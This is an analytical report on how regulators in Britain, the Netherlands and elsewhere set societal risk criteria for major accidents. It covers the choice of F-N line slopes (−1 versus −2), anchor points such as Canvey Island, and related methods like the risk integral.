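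Momal tried to measure this kind of aversion among staff at IRSN, the French nuclear safety institute. A questionnaire asked them by how much they would have to divide an accident's probability to divide its risk by 2, 3, 5 or 10. Of the 37 respondents, between none and 30% were risk-neutral, depending on how one interprets answers that merely repeated the number in the question. The others' answers for a severe accident would correspond, on average, to lines with slopes of about −1.7 to −1.8. For a major accident, with releases comparable to Fukushima's, the slope would be steeper than −2.5. These figures are weak evidence for any particular slope, because respondents found the questions extremely difficult. Many seemed to think they were sitting a test, and some applied a rule such as squaring the number, which corresponds exactly to a slope of −2.

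### Fairness can favour the large accident

There is also an argument for the opposite of catastrophe aversion. Suppose one hazard is certain to kill a particular one of two people and spare the other, while a second hazard has a 50% chance of killing both and a 50% chance of killing neither. Both have one expected death, but the second gives the two people equal chances of dying, so someone who cares about equal chances would prefer it. If that person also judges outcomes only by the number of deaths, they prefer an even chance of zero or two deaths to one death for certain.

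The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved a general version of this in 1980. Lathrop reports that, under Keeney's conditions, a preference for equal individual risks implies a preference for rare large losses over frequent small ones with the same expected loss. Lathrop observes that this seems at odds with the aversion to catastrophe found in some public attitudes. Regulators partly avoid the conflict by limiting individual risk separately. That limit caps the risk to any one person but does not make individual risks equal, so someone who accepted all of Keeney's conditions would still object to a slope steeper than −1.

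### Adding up the harm instead

A regulator who wants to give extra weight to large accidents does not need a criterion line. HSE also used a single number, which Carter, Hirst and colleagues (2001), in *Numerical Risk Assessment and Land Use Planning*, call the risk integral. They multiply F by N at each death toll and take the area under the resulting curve. For an accident that kills n people with frequency f, F equals f all the way up to n, so the area is

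f × n²/2

With several accidents, the integral is the sum of these terms, so it equals the expected value of n²/2 and trades frequency against deaths at the same rate as a slope of −2. Carter and colleagues, all of HSE, described the integral as including a "substantial allowance" for risk aversion and thought this appropriate for chemical sites. Hirst had recast a weighted risk integral as an expected utility in 1998.

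HSE used a version of the integral, divided by the area of the plot, to advise on new buildings near chemical sites. In an example from Carter and colleagues, 30 houses on 1.2 hectares, exposed to a risk of one in a million a year, score about 2,500, which was HSE's threshold for a significant risk. That score is consistent with counting n residents as n(n+1)/2, the whole-number equivalent of n²/2, if the houses have about 77 residents, or 2.6 each. Doubling the number of residents on the same plot would then roughly quadruple the score.

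The risk integral in HSE's later guidance for inspectors has an inferred exponent of 1.4, which implies a weaker aversion. With that exponent, one accident with 1,000 deaths counts as much as 630 accidents with 10 deaths, instead of 10,000.

An integral counts every accident, so it avoids Evans and Verlander's objection that criterion lines judge combined systems inconsistently. Changing the slope of a line does not remove the inconsistency, and two systems that each fail can pass when combined. Suppose the line is F = 1/N², one system kills 10 people with a frequency of 0.015 a year, and another kills 100 with a frequency of 0.00015 a year. Each exceeds its limit by 50%, but together they reach only 76% of the combined limit of 2/N² and pass. Under a limit on expected disutility, with n² as the disutility of n deaths, each system would score 1.5 against a limit of 1 and the pair would score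 3 against a limit of 2, so both systems and the pair would fail.

Aven and Abrahamsen (2008) showed that risk acceptance criteria can also violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that mixing the same third risk into two options must not reverse a preference between them. On the −2 line through the British anchor, a site whose only possible accident kills 10 people with a frequency of 0.0045 a year is at 90% of its limit. A site whose only possible accident kills 1,000 people once every 2 million years is exactly at its limit, so the first site looks slightly better. If both sites add a possible accident that kills 10 people with a frequency of 0.002 a year, the first rises to 130% of the limit and fails, while the second stays at 100% and passes.

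### A guide to judgement

The usual reply is that a criterion line is an aid to judgement and need not behave like a utility function. HSE called its figures guidelines. In the nuclear industry, according to *Quantitative safety goals and criteria as a basis for decision making*, the dominant opinion is that regulators should treat numerical safety goals as "one factor in arriving at regulatory judgement", not as strict limits. *Societal risk criteria*, a guide by the consultancy TÜV Rheinland, says that F-N criteria have drawbacks but are helpful in context, partly because a steep line favours designs with less potential for large accidents.

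In *Can the theory of risk evaluation and management be applied to land-use* (2025), Mark Schaerlaekens, an official in the Flemish government, adds an argument for common criteria based on fairness and predictability. He compares criteria with speed limits, which are the same for a racing driver and a poor driver even though their risks differ. Companies that handle dangerous substances can plan around a common standard more easily than around a separate decision about each site.

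The strength of this reply depends on what happens to a site whose F-N curve crosses the line. If an inspector examines the whole curve and asks what the operator could improve, the inconsistencies do little harm, because the inspector can see the accidents that the test leaves out. If the authority refuses permission, the worst point of the curve decides the outcome, and the objections apply in full.

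The Flemish criterion line stops at a maximum number of casualties, and a site that could exceed it fails however unlikely the accident is. No value of α can reproduce this rule. Schaerlaekens defends it with the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's rules for risk-taking, which have a strict order of priority: dismiss unrealistic possibilities, then avoid catastrophes, and only then minimise expected deaths. On this view, a realistic accident with more than 1,000 casualties is a catastrophe to avoid, and no number of smaller accidents can outweigh it. The rule therefore depends on which accidents count as realistic. Schaerlaekens concedes that this is hard to decide, and wants the Flemish debate to concentrate on which scenarios analysts should leave out of the calculation.

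## How did regulators choose the points their lines pass through?

Britain took its anchor point from a political decision. Ministers judged the remaining risk at one industrial area on the Thames to be just tolerable, and HSE based a limit for other sites on the estimate for that area. Two other methods start from a calculation. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, works out how many deaths a year the economic value of a shipping trade could justify. The risk consultant Vladimir Trbojevic proposed scaling up the legal limit on the risk to one person.

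### The decision on Canvey Island

Ideally, a regulator would multiply the total harm an accident could do by its probability and weigh the result against the benefits of the activity. The 1992 revision of HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) outlines this calculation. The harm would include the deaths, with an allowance for society's extra aversion to losing many people at once, as well as the lost plant and land and the shock to political life. HSE did not think anyone could do the calculation yet. The only alternative it saw was to choose one large accident as a reference point and compare its probability with those of other major events that Britain took precautions against.

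HSE chose an accident at Canvey Island in Essex. According to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a handbook on industrial accidents, the study of the area began with a proposal to withdraw planning permission for an additional refinery. HSE published the first report in 1978, covering operations across the whole Canvey Island and Thurrock area rather than a single company's site.

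The study led to safety improvements. *Risques inhérents aux différentes sources d'énergie*, an article in the International Atomic Energy Agency's Bulletin, estimates that they would reduce the yearly risk of death that the existing plants posed to an individual from 530 to 130 in a million. Even the lower figure is above the 100 in a million that HSE later suggested as the maximum for any member of the public.

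HSE calculated that the improvements had reduced the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

This is a weak basis for a general limit. Ministers tolerated a risk of this size at existing installations, but they might also have tolerated one twice as large, so their real limit may have been higher. For a new site it may have been lower, because refusing permission usually costs less than closing a working refinery.

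HSE checked the figure against other large risks. The specification for the Thames Barrier, which protects London from flooding, required the yearly chance of a tide overtopping it to be below 1 in 1,000. The predicted chance of an aircraft crash in Britain killing 500 or more people was also 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE concluded that 1 in 1,000 was perhaps the most that society would tolerate for a major event it had little choice about, and that the aim should be less than 1 in 5,000. HSE thought society might reasonably demand a lower risk where it had a choice, as with nuclear power.

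To compare Canvey with nuclear power, HSE had to judge which nuclear accident would be equally bad. It chose one that would cause between 100 and 1,000 deaths, many of them from cancer years later. In 1988 it estimated that 20 modern reactors might have about a tenth of Canvey's chance of a comparable accident, which implies that about 200 reactors would match Canvey. By 1992 the estimate was between 20 and 50 reactors. The earlier calculation had taken little account of human error, while the later one allowed for it as far as was practicable. An anchor point taken from a risk assessment therefore depends on that assessment's methods. If a later analyst uses more pessimistic methods on another site, that site will look worse than Canvey even if it is equally safe.

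### From 1,500 casualties to 50 deaths

HSE kept the frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year but lowered the number of deaths attached to it. The figure of 1,500 casualties could include injured people, but HSE's director, John Rimington, treated it as a number of deaths. Connor's *Parliament and Politics*, a newspaper report on the 1992 document, quotes him as saying that the Canvey accident "would kill 1,500 people", either at once or soon afterwards.

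In a 1991 study of the transport of dangerous goods, a government advisory committee drew on the second Canvey report to set its limit for a local community at a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident killing 500 or more people. Williamson (1992), in *Risks from the Transport of Explosives*, called this the "Canvey point". The committee thought the hazards of transport were similar enough to Canvey's to borrow the figure. It drew a line with a slope of −1 through the point, with no adjustment for aversion to large accidents, although questions came up about whether explosives needed one. It considered risks negligible below a parallel line a thousand times lower.

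In 2001 HSE applied the advisory committee's frequency limit to accidents with 50 or more deaths, although the committee had set it for 500 or more. HSE wrote that the criterion came from Canvey and that the committee had endorsed the limit. It gave no reason for lowering the number of deaths where it set out the new point.

The next table shows the line with a slope of −1 through each of the three points. Only the lower two come from British criteria. The first is hypothetical and uses Rimington's reading of the 1,500 casualties as deaths.

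| Anchor point at 1 in 5,000 a year | C | Limit for 50 or more deaths | Limit for 1,500 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 deaths | 0.3 | 1 in 167 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 500 deaths (1991) | 0.1 | 1 in 500 a year | 1 in 15,000 a year |
| 50 deaths (2001) | 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 150,000 a year |

Lowering the anchor's death toll from 1,500 to 50 makes a line of slope −1 stricter by a factor of 30 for accidents of every size. With a slope of −2, the same change would make the line 900 times stricter, because dividing the anchor's death toll by k lowers a line of slope −α by a factor of k^α.

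Canvey would fail the 2001 criterion that HSE derived from it. If its chance of an accident with 1,500 deaths was 1 in 5,000 a year, that was 30 times the limit, so a risk that ministers had called just tolerable would be classed as intolerable.

The three points could come from the same F-N curve only if no possible accident at Canvey would have killed between 50 and 1,500 people, which is hard to believe of an area with refineries and chemical stores.

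Two other arguments could better explain why the 2001 limit is stricter. The Canvey estimate was for a whole industrial area, while the 2001 limit applies to one company's site, which should arguably get only part of the area's allowance. HSE also wrote in 2001 that the criterion was particularly for accidents where people have some choice about accepting the hazard, and it had said in 1992 that society might demand a lower risk in such cases. HSE did not give either argument as its reason, and neither leads to a factor of exactly ten.

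The change matters because, as HSE told its inspectors, Britain had adopted no other criterion for societal risk. In 2009, O'Donnell reported that about 50 of roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the 2001 limit. To fail against the 1991 line, a site would have had to exceed the 2001 limit by more than a factor of ten.

### What a trade is worth

The transport study also contains a rough version of the economic approach. To judge other ports, the committee scaled the tolerable risk at Canvey in proportion to the tonnage of dangerous goods each port handled, and called the resulting line a local scrutiny level. For a port with a fifth of Canvey's tonnage, C would be 0.02 instead of 0.1. A risk near this level was high for the amount of trade and deserved special study, but was not necessarily intolerable. For ports busier than Canvey, the scrutiny level would lie above the intolerable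 line, so only the intolerable line applied.

The IMO's method replaces tonnage with money. It has three steps:

1. Estimate the yearly economic value of a ship or a type of shipping.
2. Multiply it by the number of deaths per unit of economic output in comparable industries. This gives a tolerable number of expected deaths per year.
3. Divide that number by the harmonic sum up to the largest possible death toll, which gives C for a line with a slope of −1.

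Suppose a tanker with a crew of 25 contributes $10 million a year, and comparable industries have one death for every $1 billion of output. Both figures are invented. The tanker's tolerable number of expected deaths is then 0.01 a year. The harmonic sum up to 25 is 3.82, so C is 0.0026, and the line permits an accident that kills the whole crew about once every 9,500 years.

Spouge and Skjong derived a line for a ship with 1,000 passengers. Its C is about 0.005, which permits the loss of 1,000 people about once every 200,000 years. The line is about half as high as the British line for a chemical site.

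The economic value determines how many deaths the method allows in total, but not how they should be spread over small and large accidents. If the tanker's line had a slope of −2 and the same 0.01 expected deaths for a ship whose F-N curve matches the line, C would be 0.0062. An accident that kills the whole crew would then be tolerable only once every 100,000 years. That is more than ten times stricter than with a slope of −1, although the ship's value and its expected deaths are the same. Choosing −1 is a separate judgement that large accidents should not get extra weight.

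The second step also has a weakness, because it uses the present ratio of deaths to output in other industries as a standard and so assumes that those industries are acceptably safe. If they become safer, the limit for ships falls, even if nothing about ships has changed.

A trade's total value also does not show who benefits. HSE gave the example of a dam, which imposes a risk on people living nearby while others further away share the benefits. This objection is weaker for a tanker's crew, who are paid to be on board, than for people who live beside a port.

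### From one person's risk to a whole site

The third approach starts with the limit on individual risk, which many regulators already have. In Britain, that limit also came from observing what people put up with. HSE found that an annual risk of death of around 1 in 1,000 was the most that large groups of workers ordinarily accepted in any industry. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and demolition workers faced more. HSE set the limit for the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, which was about the average annual risk of dying in a traffic accident.

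An analyst can turn the individual limit into a limit for a site because the expected deaths from a hazard equal the sum of the risks to everyone exposed to it. If ten people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a year, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 per year, whether they would die separately or all together. The maximum expected deaths per year for a site is therefore the individual limit multiplied by the number of people exposed.

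The block of flats from the start of this report has 300 residents. If each bore the maximum risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, there would be 0.03 expected deaths a year. If the tank's only possible accident kills all 300, the anchor point is 300 deaths at 1 in 10,000 a year, and C is 0.03, three times the British value. If the tank could have accidents of every size up to 300 deaths, C is 0.03 divided by the harmonic sum of 6.28, or 0.0048, about half the British value. With that C, accidents with 50 or more deaths would be tolerable once every 10,500 years.

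The same individual limit therefore gives two lines that differ by a factor of six, depending on the kind of site the regulator has in mind. The number of people exposed matters even more. If 30,000 people lived near the tank, the maximum would be 3 expected deaths a year. Dividing by the harmonic sum up to 30,000 gives a C of 0.28, which permits an accident that kills 50 or more people about once every 180 years. The limit becomes looser as a hazard threatens more people, although societal limits are meant to restrain such hazards.

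A regulator can avoid this by choosing one reference population and using the resulting line everywhere. With the harmonic sum, the British line corresponds to about 715 people who each bear a risk of 1 in 10,000. If a single accident is assumed to kill everyone, it corresponds to 100 people. The individual limit does not determine which population is right, so the regulator has to judge the size of a typical community instead of the frequency of a large accident.

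The height of a line also depends on the limit chosen for individual risk. At a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Hinkley Point, the inspector, Michael Barnes, suggested a limit of 1 in 100,000 for members of the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the highest risk that anyone should tolerate from a large industrial plant, but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations. Using his figure would lower every line in the example by a factor of ten.

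HSE once found that its limit on the individual risk to workers matched its F-N line in one case. After the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, a public inquiry recommended that offshore operators calculate the chance of a fire or explosion breaching the refuge where workers shelter. HSE suggested that a breach should happen less than once in 1,000 years, the same frequency as its limit on individual risk. If a breach killed everyone on a platform with 100 people on board, this limit would correspond to 100 deaths at 1 in 1,000 a year. That point lies on the 1991 line through 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000, because both points have a C of 0.1. HSE plotted the point for illustration and warned readers not to infer a more sophisticated use from its position.

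### What the British point covers

HSE proposed the 50-death criterion for a "single major industrial activity". Examples are all the chemical manufacturing and storage that one company controls at one location, a cross-country pipeline, and a railway line that carries dangerous goods. The result of the test can depend on what is counted as one activity. Suppose two neighbouring companies each have a possible accident that would kill 50 people, with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, which is exactly the limit. If one company buys the other and HSE assesses the combined site as a whole, the frequency becomes 1 in 2,500 a year and the risk is intolerable, although people nearby are in no more danger.

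The criterion also does not limit the total risk to the country. If all of the roughly 1,400 major hazard sites were at the limit, Britain could expect an accident with 50 or more deaths about every three and a half years. Most sites are far below the limit, so this rate is an upper bound. The 1991 committee had faced the same problem with transport. It multiplied Canvey's risk per tonne by the tonnage for all of Britain, but could not decide whether exceeding the resulting national line would make the risk intolerable.

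HSE also did not apply the criterion to proposals for new buildings near existing plants. Refusing permission for unbuilt houses is relatively cheap, while reducing the risk to existing houses may require expensive changes to the plant. HSE based its planning advice mainly on individual risk. It advised against most significant housing developments where the yearly risk to a hypothetical resident was above 10 in a million and did not object where it was below 1 in a million. Between those levels, it looked more closely at the number of people and how vulnerable they were.

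The anchor point counts only deaths. HSE noted that there are no generally agreed weights for comparing the death of a child with that of an elderly person, for deaths from a dreaded cause such as cancer, or for irreversible effects on future generations. A hazard that mainly causes one of these harms could meet the criterion and still cause more concern than one that fails it.

HSE based its criterion on a decision about industrial installations, which fits its warning that the criterion might not suit a burst dam. FERC's upper line for American dams is lower, permitting a failure that kills 50 or more people only once every 50,000 years, a tenth of the frequency that HSE would tolerate at a chemical site.

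## Why did some regulators choose −2 and others −1?

Dutch officials chose −2 in the 1980s because they thought the public was averse to large disasters, and −2 was among the steepest slopes then in circulation. British officials assumed −1 without giving a reason. A later review provided one, finding little evidence that people object to accidents because many die at once. One formula does produce −2, but it seems to have been fitted to the Dutch line afterwards.

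### A line for filling stations

The Dutch line, F = 0.001/N², began with rules for stations selling liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) as motor fuel. In 1978 a road tanker exploded at one of these stations, in Wijchen. Nobody was hurt, but the chief environmental inspector told inspectors, without waiting for legislation, to refuse permits to stations with too many neighbours. The rule allowed no buildings within 25 metres of the tank or filling point, and at most two houses or ten office workers between 25 and 50 metres away.

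Ale (2005), in *Risk is of all Time*, traces the anchor point to this rule. Officials combined the rule with their limit on individual risk, 1 in a million a year, to get 10 deaths at 1 in 100,000 a year. The individual limit came from flood protection. After a flood killed almost 2,000 people in 1953, a government committee proposed dikes high enough that water would reach the top only once in 10,000 years. Ale estimates that a dike collapses a tenth as often as water reaches its top, and that a resident's chance of drowning is a tenth of the chance of collapse, which gives 1 in a million.

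The officials wanted the line to reflect an apparent aversion to large disasters, so its slope had to be steeper than −1. Ale says that values in the literature ran from −1.2 to −2, and that they settled on −2. Through the same anchor point, a slope of −1.2 would have permitted an accident with 100 or more deaths once every 1.6 million years, while −2 permits one every 10 million years. Ale doesn't explain why they chose the steepest value. One of the works cited for the range dates from 1990, after the government had published the policy, so part of the list must have been put together afterwards.

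Ale, who was involved in the policy from its early stages, gives its history in *Third-Party Risk Policies in the Netherlands* (2023). According to Ale, the government first set limits for societal risk in a memorandum on LPG, which it sent to parliament in February 1984. It then set limits for hazardous activities in general in *Premises for Risk Management*, which appeared in preliminary form with the environmental programme for 1986–1990 and in full a few years later. Officials knew hardly anything about the risks outside the chemical industry, so they postponed binding rules until they could see what effect the limits would have. For LPG the consequences were already clear. About 800 stations exceeded the limits, and the government dealt with only 204 of them before the money ran out.

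Officials developed the line for filling stations, but it later applied to every site covered by the Seveso directive, the European law on major industrial hazards. Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, a doctoral thesis on Dutch safety policy, points out that these sites differ greatly in character and size. The slope matters much more for some of them than for others. If the worst accident at a filling station would kill 20 people, the Dutch line permits it once every 400,000 years. A line with a slope of −1 through the same anchor point permits it once every 200,000 years, a difference of a factor of two. For a refinery accident with 1,000 deaths, the two lines permit one every billion years and one every 10 million years, a factor of 100. Officials did not have to think hard about accidents of that size while the policy covered only filling stations.

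A fireworks depot in the town of Enschede exploded in 2000 and killed 22 people. In 2004 a government decree made the individual limit legally binding, but the societal line remained a reference value. According to TU Delft, a local authority may approve a site whether or not its F-N curve crosses the line, but it must justify the approval either way.

The Dutch rule for nuclear plants looks different and is the same line. It limits accidents that kill at least 10 people to 1 in 100,000 a year, and for N times as many deaths the permitted frequency is N² times lower. Writing M for the total number of deaths, so that M = 10N, the limit is

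0.00001/N² = 0.00001/(M/10)² = 0.001/M²

### A formula that produces −2

The Dutch committee that advised on flood defences took another approach. It proposed in 1985 that the government should judge an activity by its effect on the whole country, and engineers at Delft developed the idea in the 1990s. Their rule is

E + kσ ≤ 100β

where E is the expected number of deaths a year from the activity nationwide and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how far the yearly toll typically strays from E. The constant k, usually 3, sets how much that spread counts. The policy factor β is higher for voluntary activities with a direct benefit. It is 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving a car and 0.01 for living near a factory.

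To get a limit for one site, suppose that the country has m independent sites, and that each has a single possible accident, which kills n people with probability p a year. Across all the sites,

E = mpn

σ² = mp(1 − p)n² ≈ mpn²

The standard deviation is therefore about n√(mp), and the rule becomes

n × mp + k × n√(mp) ≤ 100β

When accidents are rare even across the whole country, mp is far below 1 and its square root is much larger than mp itself. If mp is 0.0001, for example, the square root is 0.01. The first term then hardly matters, and dropping it leaves

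p ≤ C/n², with C = (100β/(k√m))²

With β = 0.03, k = 3 and 1,000 sites, C is 0.001, the Dutch value. The exponent comes from the variance, σ², which is proportional to p × n². If n is ten times larger, p must be a hundred times smaller to keep the variance the same.

As a check on the approximation, the next table shows both terms calculated in full for 1,000 sites exactly on the Dutch line. The rule's limit is 3.

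| Deaths n | Yearly probability at each site | E | 3σ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 0.0000001 | 0.01 | 3.0 | 3.01 |

The rule and the line agree closely from 10 deaths upwards. At one death the rule is stricter, permitting a probability of about 0.0006 instead of 0.001.

TU Delft's explanation contains a misprint that would hide this result. It gives the variance for a single site as p(1 − p)N, but the last factor should be N². For an accident that kills 100 people with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the printed formula gives a standard deviation of 0.1. The correct figure is 1.0, and the chapter's table has 0.995. The table has an error for the other system in the example, which kills 1 person with a probability of 1 in 100. It lists the variance, 0.0099, instead of the standard deviation, 0.0995. The two systems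 have equal expected deaths, but the one with the larger accident has ten times the standard deviation.

The formula makes −2 look less arbitrary than it was, but it does not show that the public is that averse to disasters. It gives the same slope for any positive k, however little weight the regulator puts on the standard deviation, provided the accidents are rare enough. Doubling k to 6 cuts C to a quarter of its value without changing the slope. Setting k to zero leaves only a limit on expected deaths, which for the same 1,000 sites is the line F = 0.003/N, with a slope of −1.

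A regulator also has no obvious reason to care about the standard deviation. A hazard that is certain to kill 100 people this year has an E of 100 and a standard deviation of 0, so it scores 100. A hazard with an even chance of killing 100 people or nobody has an E of 50 and a standard deviation of 50, so with k = 3 it scores 200. Anyone who applied the rule here would choose certain death for 100 people over an even chance of it. The problem disappears at the tiny probabilities for which engineers use the rule, but it suggests that the rule is a convenient recipe rather than a principle that determines the right slope.

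The derivation also depends on each site having only one possible accident. If all 1,000 sites had F-N curves following the Dutch line up to 1,000 deaths, their total E would be 1.6 and σ 3.7, for a score of about 12.6. That is four times the rule's limit, although every site would meet the criterion.

The evidence suggests that the engineers fitted the rule to the line. The government set its first limits in 1984, a year before the committee published, and Ale's account of how officials chose the slope mentions aversion and the literature but no standard deviations. *What is acceptable risk?* (Wessels and van Hengel, 1993) still compared the committee's approach with the environment ministry's as two separate ones. The strongest clue is the value of β, which must be 0.03 for the rule to match the line, while the table of policy factors gives 0.01 for factories and LPG stations. With 0.01,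 C would be 0.00011, and the line would be nine times stricter than the one the government adopted.

For the 100 or so Dutch areas protected by dikes, TU Delft uses β = 0.1, because people who live there get some benefit from the location. It obtains a C of 0.11, about 110 times the value for industrial sites, with the same slope.

### How Britain arrived at −1

In 2001 Britain's HSE set its 50-death limit as a single point with no slope, and did not adopt the −1 line that the 1991 transport committee had drawn. It was still averse to large accidents. The risk integral it used that year for planning advice around chemical sites gave a single accident as much extra weight for its size as a slope of −2 does.

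In its guidance for inspectors, HSE turned the point into usable boundaries by assuming that it lay on a line with a slope of −1. HSE said only that its risk policy unit had confirmed this assumption, and gave no argument about how bad large accidents are.

Inspectors could not compare most sites with the line, because few had an F-N curve. A full risk analysis was slow and needed specialists, and site operators were reluctant to pay for one. HSE therefore developed ARICOMAH, a screening tool that roughly estimated a site's societal risk from the frequency of its deadliest possible accident and the number of people that accident could kill. Both ARICOMAH and QuickFN, the more refined tool for common substances such as chlorine, calculated the weighted risk integral with the inferred exponent of 1.4.

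HSE thus had both a neutral line and a weighted score, and the two ranked sites differently. If one site's only possible accident kills 50 people and another's kills 1,000, and both sites are exactly at the limit set by the −1 line, they have equal expected deaths and are equally bad by that criterion. With an exponent of 1.4, however, the second site's score is 3.3 times as high.

The government held a public consultation on societal risk in 2007, and HSE then looked for evidence to settle whether the numbers should include such a weight. According to O'Donnell, a literature review found little evidence that society is averse to accidents simply because they kill many people. People did, however, react more strongly to some kinds of accident, especially those they dreaded. They also wanted more effort to prevent accidents that seemed to be a warning of future ones, or for which they could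 blame a company or the government.

No value of α can express these reactions, because a criterion line distinguishes accidents only by how many people they kill. A steep line would treat a toxic release and a coach crash alike if each killed 50 people, and it would give extra weight to an accident that killed 200 even if nobody found it especially alarming.

A second report for HSE, finished in June 2009, looked at public reactions to major disasters. It found some qualitative support for considering the size of accidents in decisions, but the balance of opinion was against including an aversion factor in the numerical estimate of risk. Under this advice, inspectors and planners could still openly take the possibility of a very large accident into account as one consideration among several, but the calculation would count every death equally.

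O'Donnell also objects on practical grounds that weighting invites "salami slicing". Suppose a developer wants to house 100 people where a single accident could kill them all. With an exponent of 1.4, the application scores 631 times the frequency of the accident. If the developer submits ten applications for 10 people each, and planners judge each one separately, the scores add up to only 251 times the frequency, although the same 100 people end up living there. With an exponent of 1, the total is 100 times the frequency either way. Planners could avoid the problem by always counting the people who already live nearby, but in 2009 HSE's advice on new buildings did not do this.

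HSE's draft criteria from that year were three parallel lines that divided the chart into four bands, with no explicit aversion to large disasters. One line ran through the 2001 point. HSE would have advised firmly against new building near any site whose F-N curve was well above the top line. It planned to start using the new approach in 2010 or 2011.

HSE went further in its guidance for inspectors, telling them to judge sites by PLL even though the screening tools still calculated the weighted integral. Within about a decade, HSE had gone from weighting large accidents as heavily as the Dutch did to giving them no extra weight.

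### Other countries

Steep lines are common in continental Europe. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* (Environmental Project No. 1269, 2009) reviewed practice in seven member states and found explicit criteria for societal risk only in the Netherlands and Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Both had a slope of −2. The Flemish line passes through 10 deaths at 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the Dutch frequency. The report also sets out a Danish criterion of 1 in 1,000 a year for one or more deaths, also with a slope of −2.

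France uses a grid of frequency and severity classes instead of a criterion line, with each class ten times the one before. The border of the acceptable region drops two frequency classes for each step up in severity, which is a slope of −2. The border of the unacceptable region has a slope of −1 up to the second most severe class and −2 from there to the most severe. New South Wales uses a slope of −1.5 in its indicative criteria for land-use planning.

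The next table compares lines for which both C and the slope are known. The fourth column shows how often each line permits an accident with 100 or more deaths.

| Hazard | C | Slope | 100 or more deaths | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch industrial sites | 0.001 | −2 | 1 in 10 million a year | Reference value; authorities must justify exceeding it |
| Dutch transport of dangerous goods, per kilometre | 0.01 | −2 | 1 in 1 million | Interim standard from 1996 |
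| Flemish industrial sites | 0.01 | −2 | 1 in 1 million | Government criterion, with a maximum number of casualties |
| Danish industrial sites | 0.001 | −2 | 1 in 10 million | Set out in the 2009 report |
| Swiss industrial sites | 0.001 | −2 | 1 in 10 million | Guidance on the Major Accidents Ordinance |
| British industrial sites | 0.01 | −1 | 1 in 10,000 | Guideline; the slope comes from withdrawn guidance |
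| Hong Kong hazardous installations | 0.001 | −1 | 1 in 100,000 | Planning guideline |
| US hydropower dams | 0.001 | −1 | 1 in 100,000 | FERC guideline |
| Czech road tunnels | 0.1 | −1 | 1 in 1,000 | Criterion up to 1,000 deaths |

The Dutch and Hong Kong lines both start at 1 in 1,000 a year for one or more deaths, so the hundredfold gap between them at 100 deaths is due to the slope alone. At 100 deaths, the Dutch line is 1,000 times lower than the British line, with a factor of 100 due to its steeper slope and a factor of 10 due to its lower C.

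A regulator that uses a slope of −1 may still be averse to large disasters. Hong Kong's line has that slope but ends at 1,000 deaths, and its guidelines treat larger accidents as unacceptable unless they are rarer than one in a billion years. Flanders, which uses a slope of −2, also has a maximum of about 1,000 casualties. Schaerlaekens notes that nobody recorded a clear rationale for this maximum, and that Flemish officials have since applied the same criterion to hydrogen and LPG filling stations and to wind turbines, which differ from chemical sites in scale and context.

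Values of C are comparable only if the lines cover similar things. The Dutch limit for transport looks ten times looser than the one for industrial sites, but it applies to each kilometre of a route. A 25-kilometre route with every kilometre exactly at the limit would have a total C of 0.25. Jongejan compares such a route with another of the same length, on which one kilometre has five times the permitted risk and the rest are very safe. The second route fails, even though its total risk is only about a fifth of the first one's if the other 24 kilometres have negligible risk. Jongejan would set a risk budget for the whole country and divide it among routes, ideally according to what it costs to reduce the risk on each.

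### Do the arguments support −2?

The usual argument for a steep line is about public reaction. In surveys, people rate a hazard as riskier if it could kill many people at once, and Jongejan cites this work to explain why the Netherlands has societal criteria at all. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria within the Dutch flood safety policy* gives the same reason, that many small accidents can pass almost unnoticed while one large accident can shock a nation. The British review does not flatly contradict this, since someone may dread a hazard partly because it could kill many people and still not think that each death in a large accident is worse. But the surveys do not cover how many small accidents people would accept to avoid a large one, which is what the slope measures, so at most they support some slope steeper than −1.

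Other Dutch policies are hard to reconcile with a national aversion of that strength. Jongejan points out that the cost-benefit analyses behind the country's flood defences value each death equally, however many people drown. The 1953 flood was far deadlier than any Dutch industrial accident since, so if the public demanded extra weight for large disasters, it would naturally apply to floods. The government also chose not to apply the industrial criteria to Schiphol, the national airport. Schaerlaekens defends that decision because the airport's scale and benefits differ from those of a chemical plant. On this view, the slope is part of a policy for one kind of hazard and is weak evidence of how the Dutch regard disasters in general.

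The Danish agency looked for objective reasons and found two. A very large accident can overwhelm hospitals and rescue services, so that people die who would have survived a smaller one. It can also kill so many people in one neighbourhood or workforce that the group cannot recover as it would from ordinary losses.

Overloaded hospitals are a weaker reason for a steeper line than damage to the community. If overloaded hospitals cause extra deaths, an analyst should include those deaths in N, and a regulator who also steepens the line because of them counts them twice. Damage to a community is real harm that the death toll leaves out, but it depends on the community's size. Fifty deaths in a village of 300 do more of this damage than 50 deaths spread over a city, yet the line sets the same frequency limit for both.

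Neither reason leads to a slope of −2. The agency says that there are no specific arguments for that value, since nobody can quantify the effects. Its reasoning would support a line whose slope changes with the number of deaths. The agency suggests that the slope could be −1 up to about three to five deaths, because emergency services can cope with accidents of that size and communities can adapt to them. It also suggests that the slope could be steeper than −2 above 500 to 1,000 deaths, where the damage to the community would be irreparable.

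The case for −1 is also incomplete. The lack of evidence that people weigh deaths differently in large accidents is a reason not to build in a factor of 100, but it does not show that disasters cause no indirect harm. HSE left such harm to judgement, so the aversion applied may vary from one inspector to the next, and nobody outside can check how large it was. The Dutch approach is more predictable, and a local authority that departs from the line must say why.

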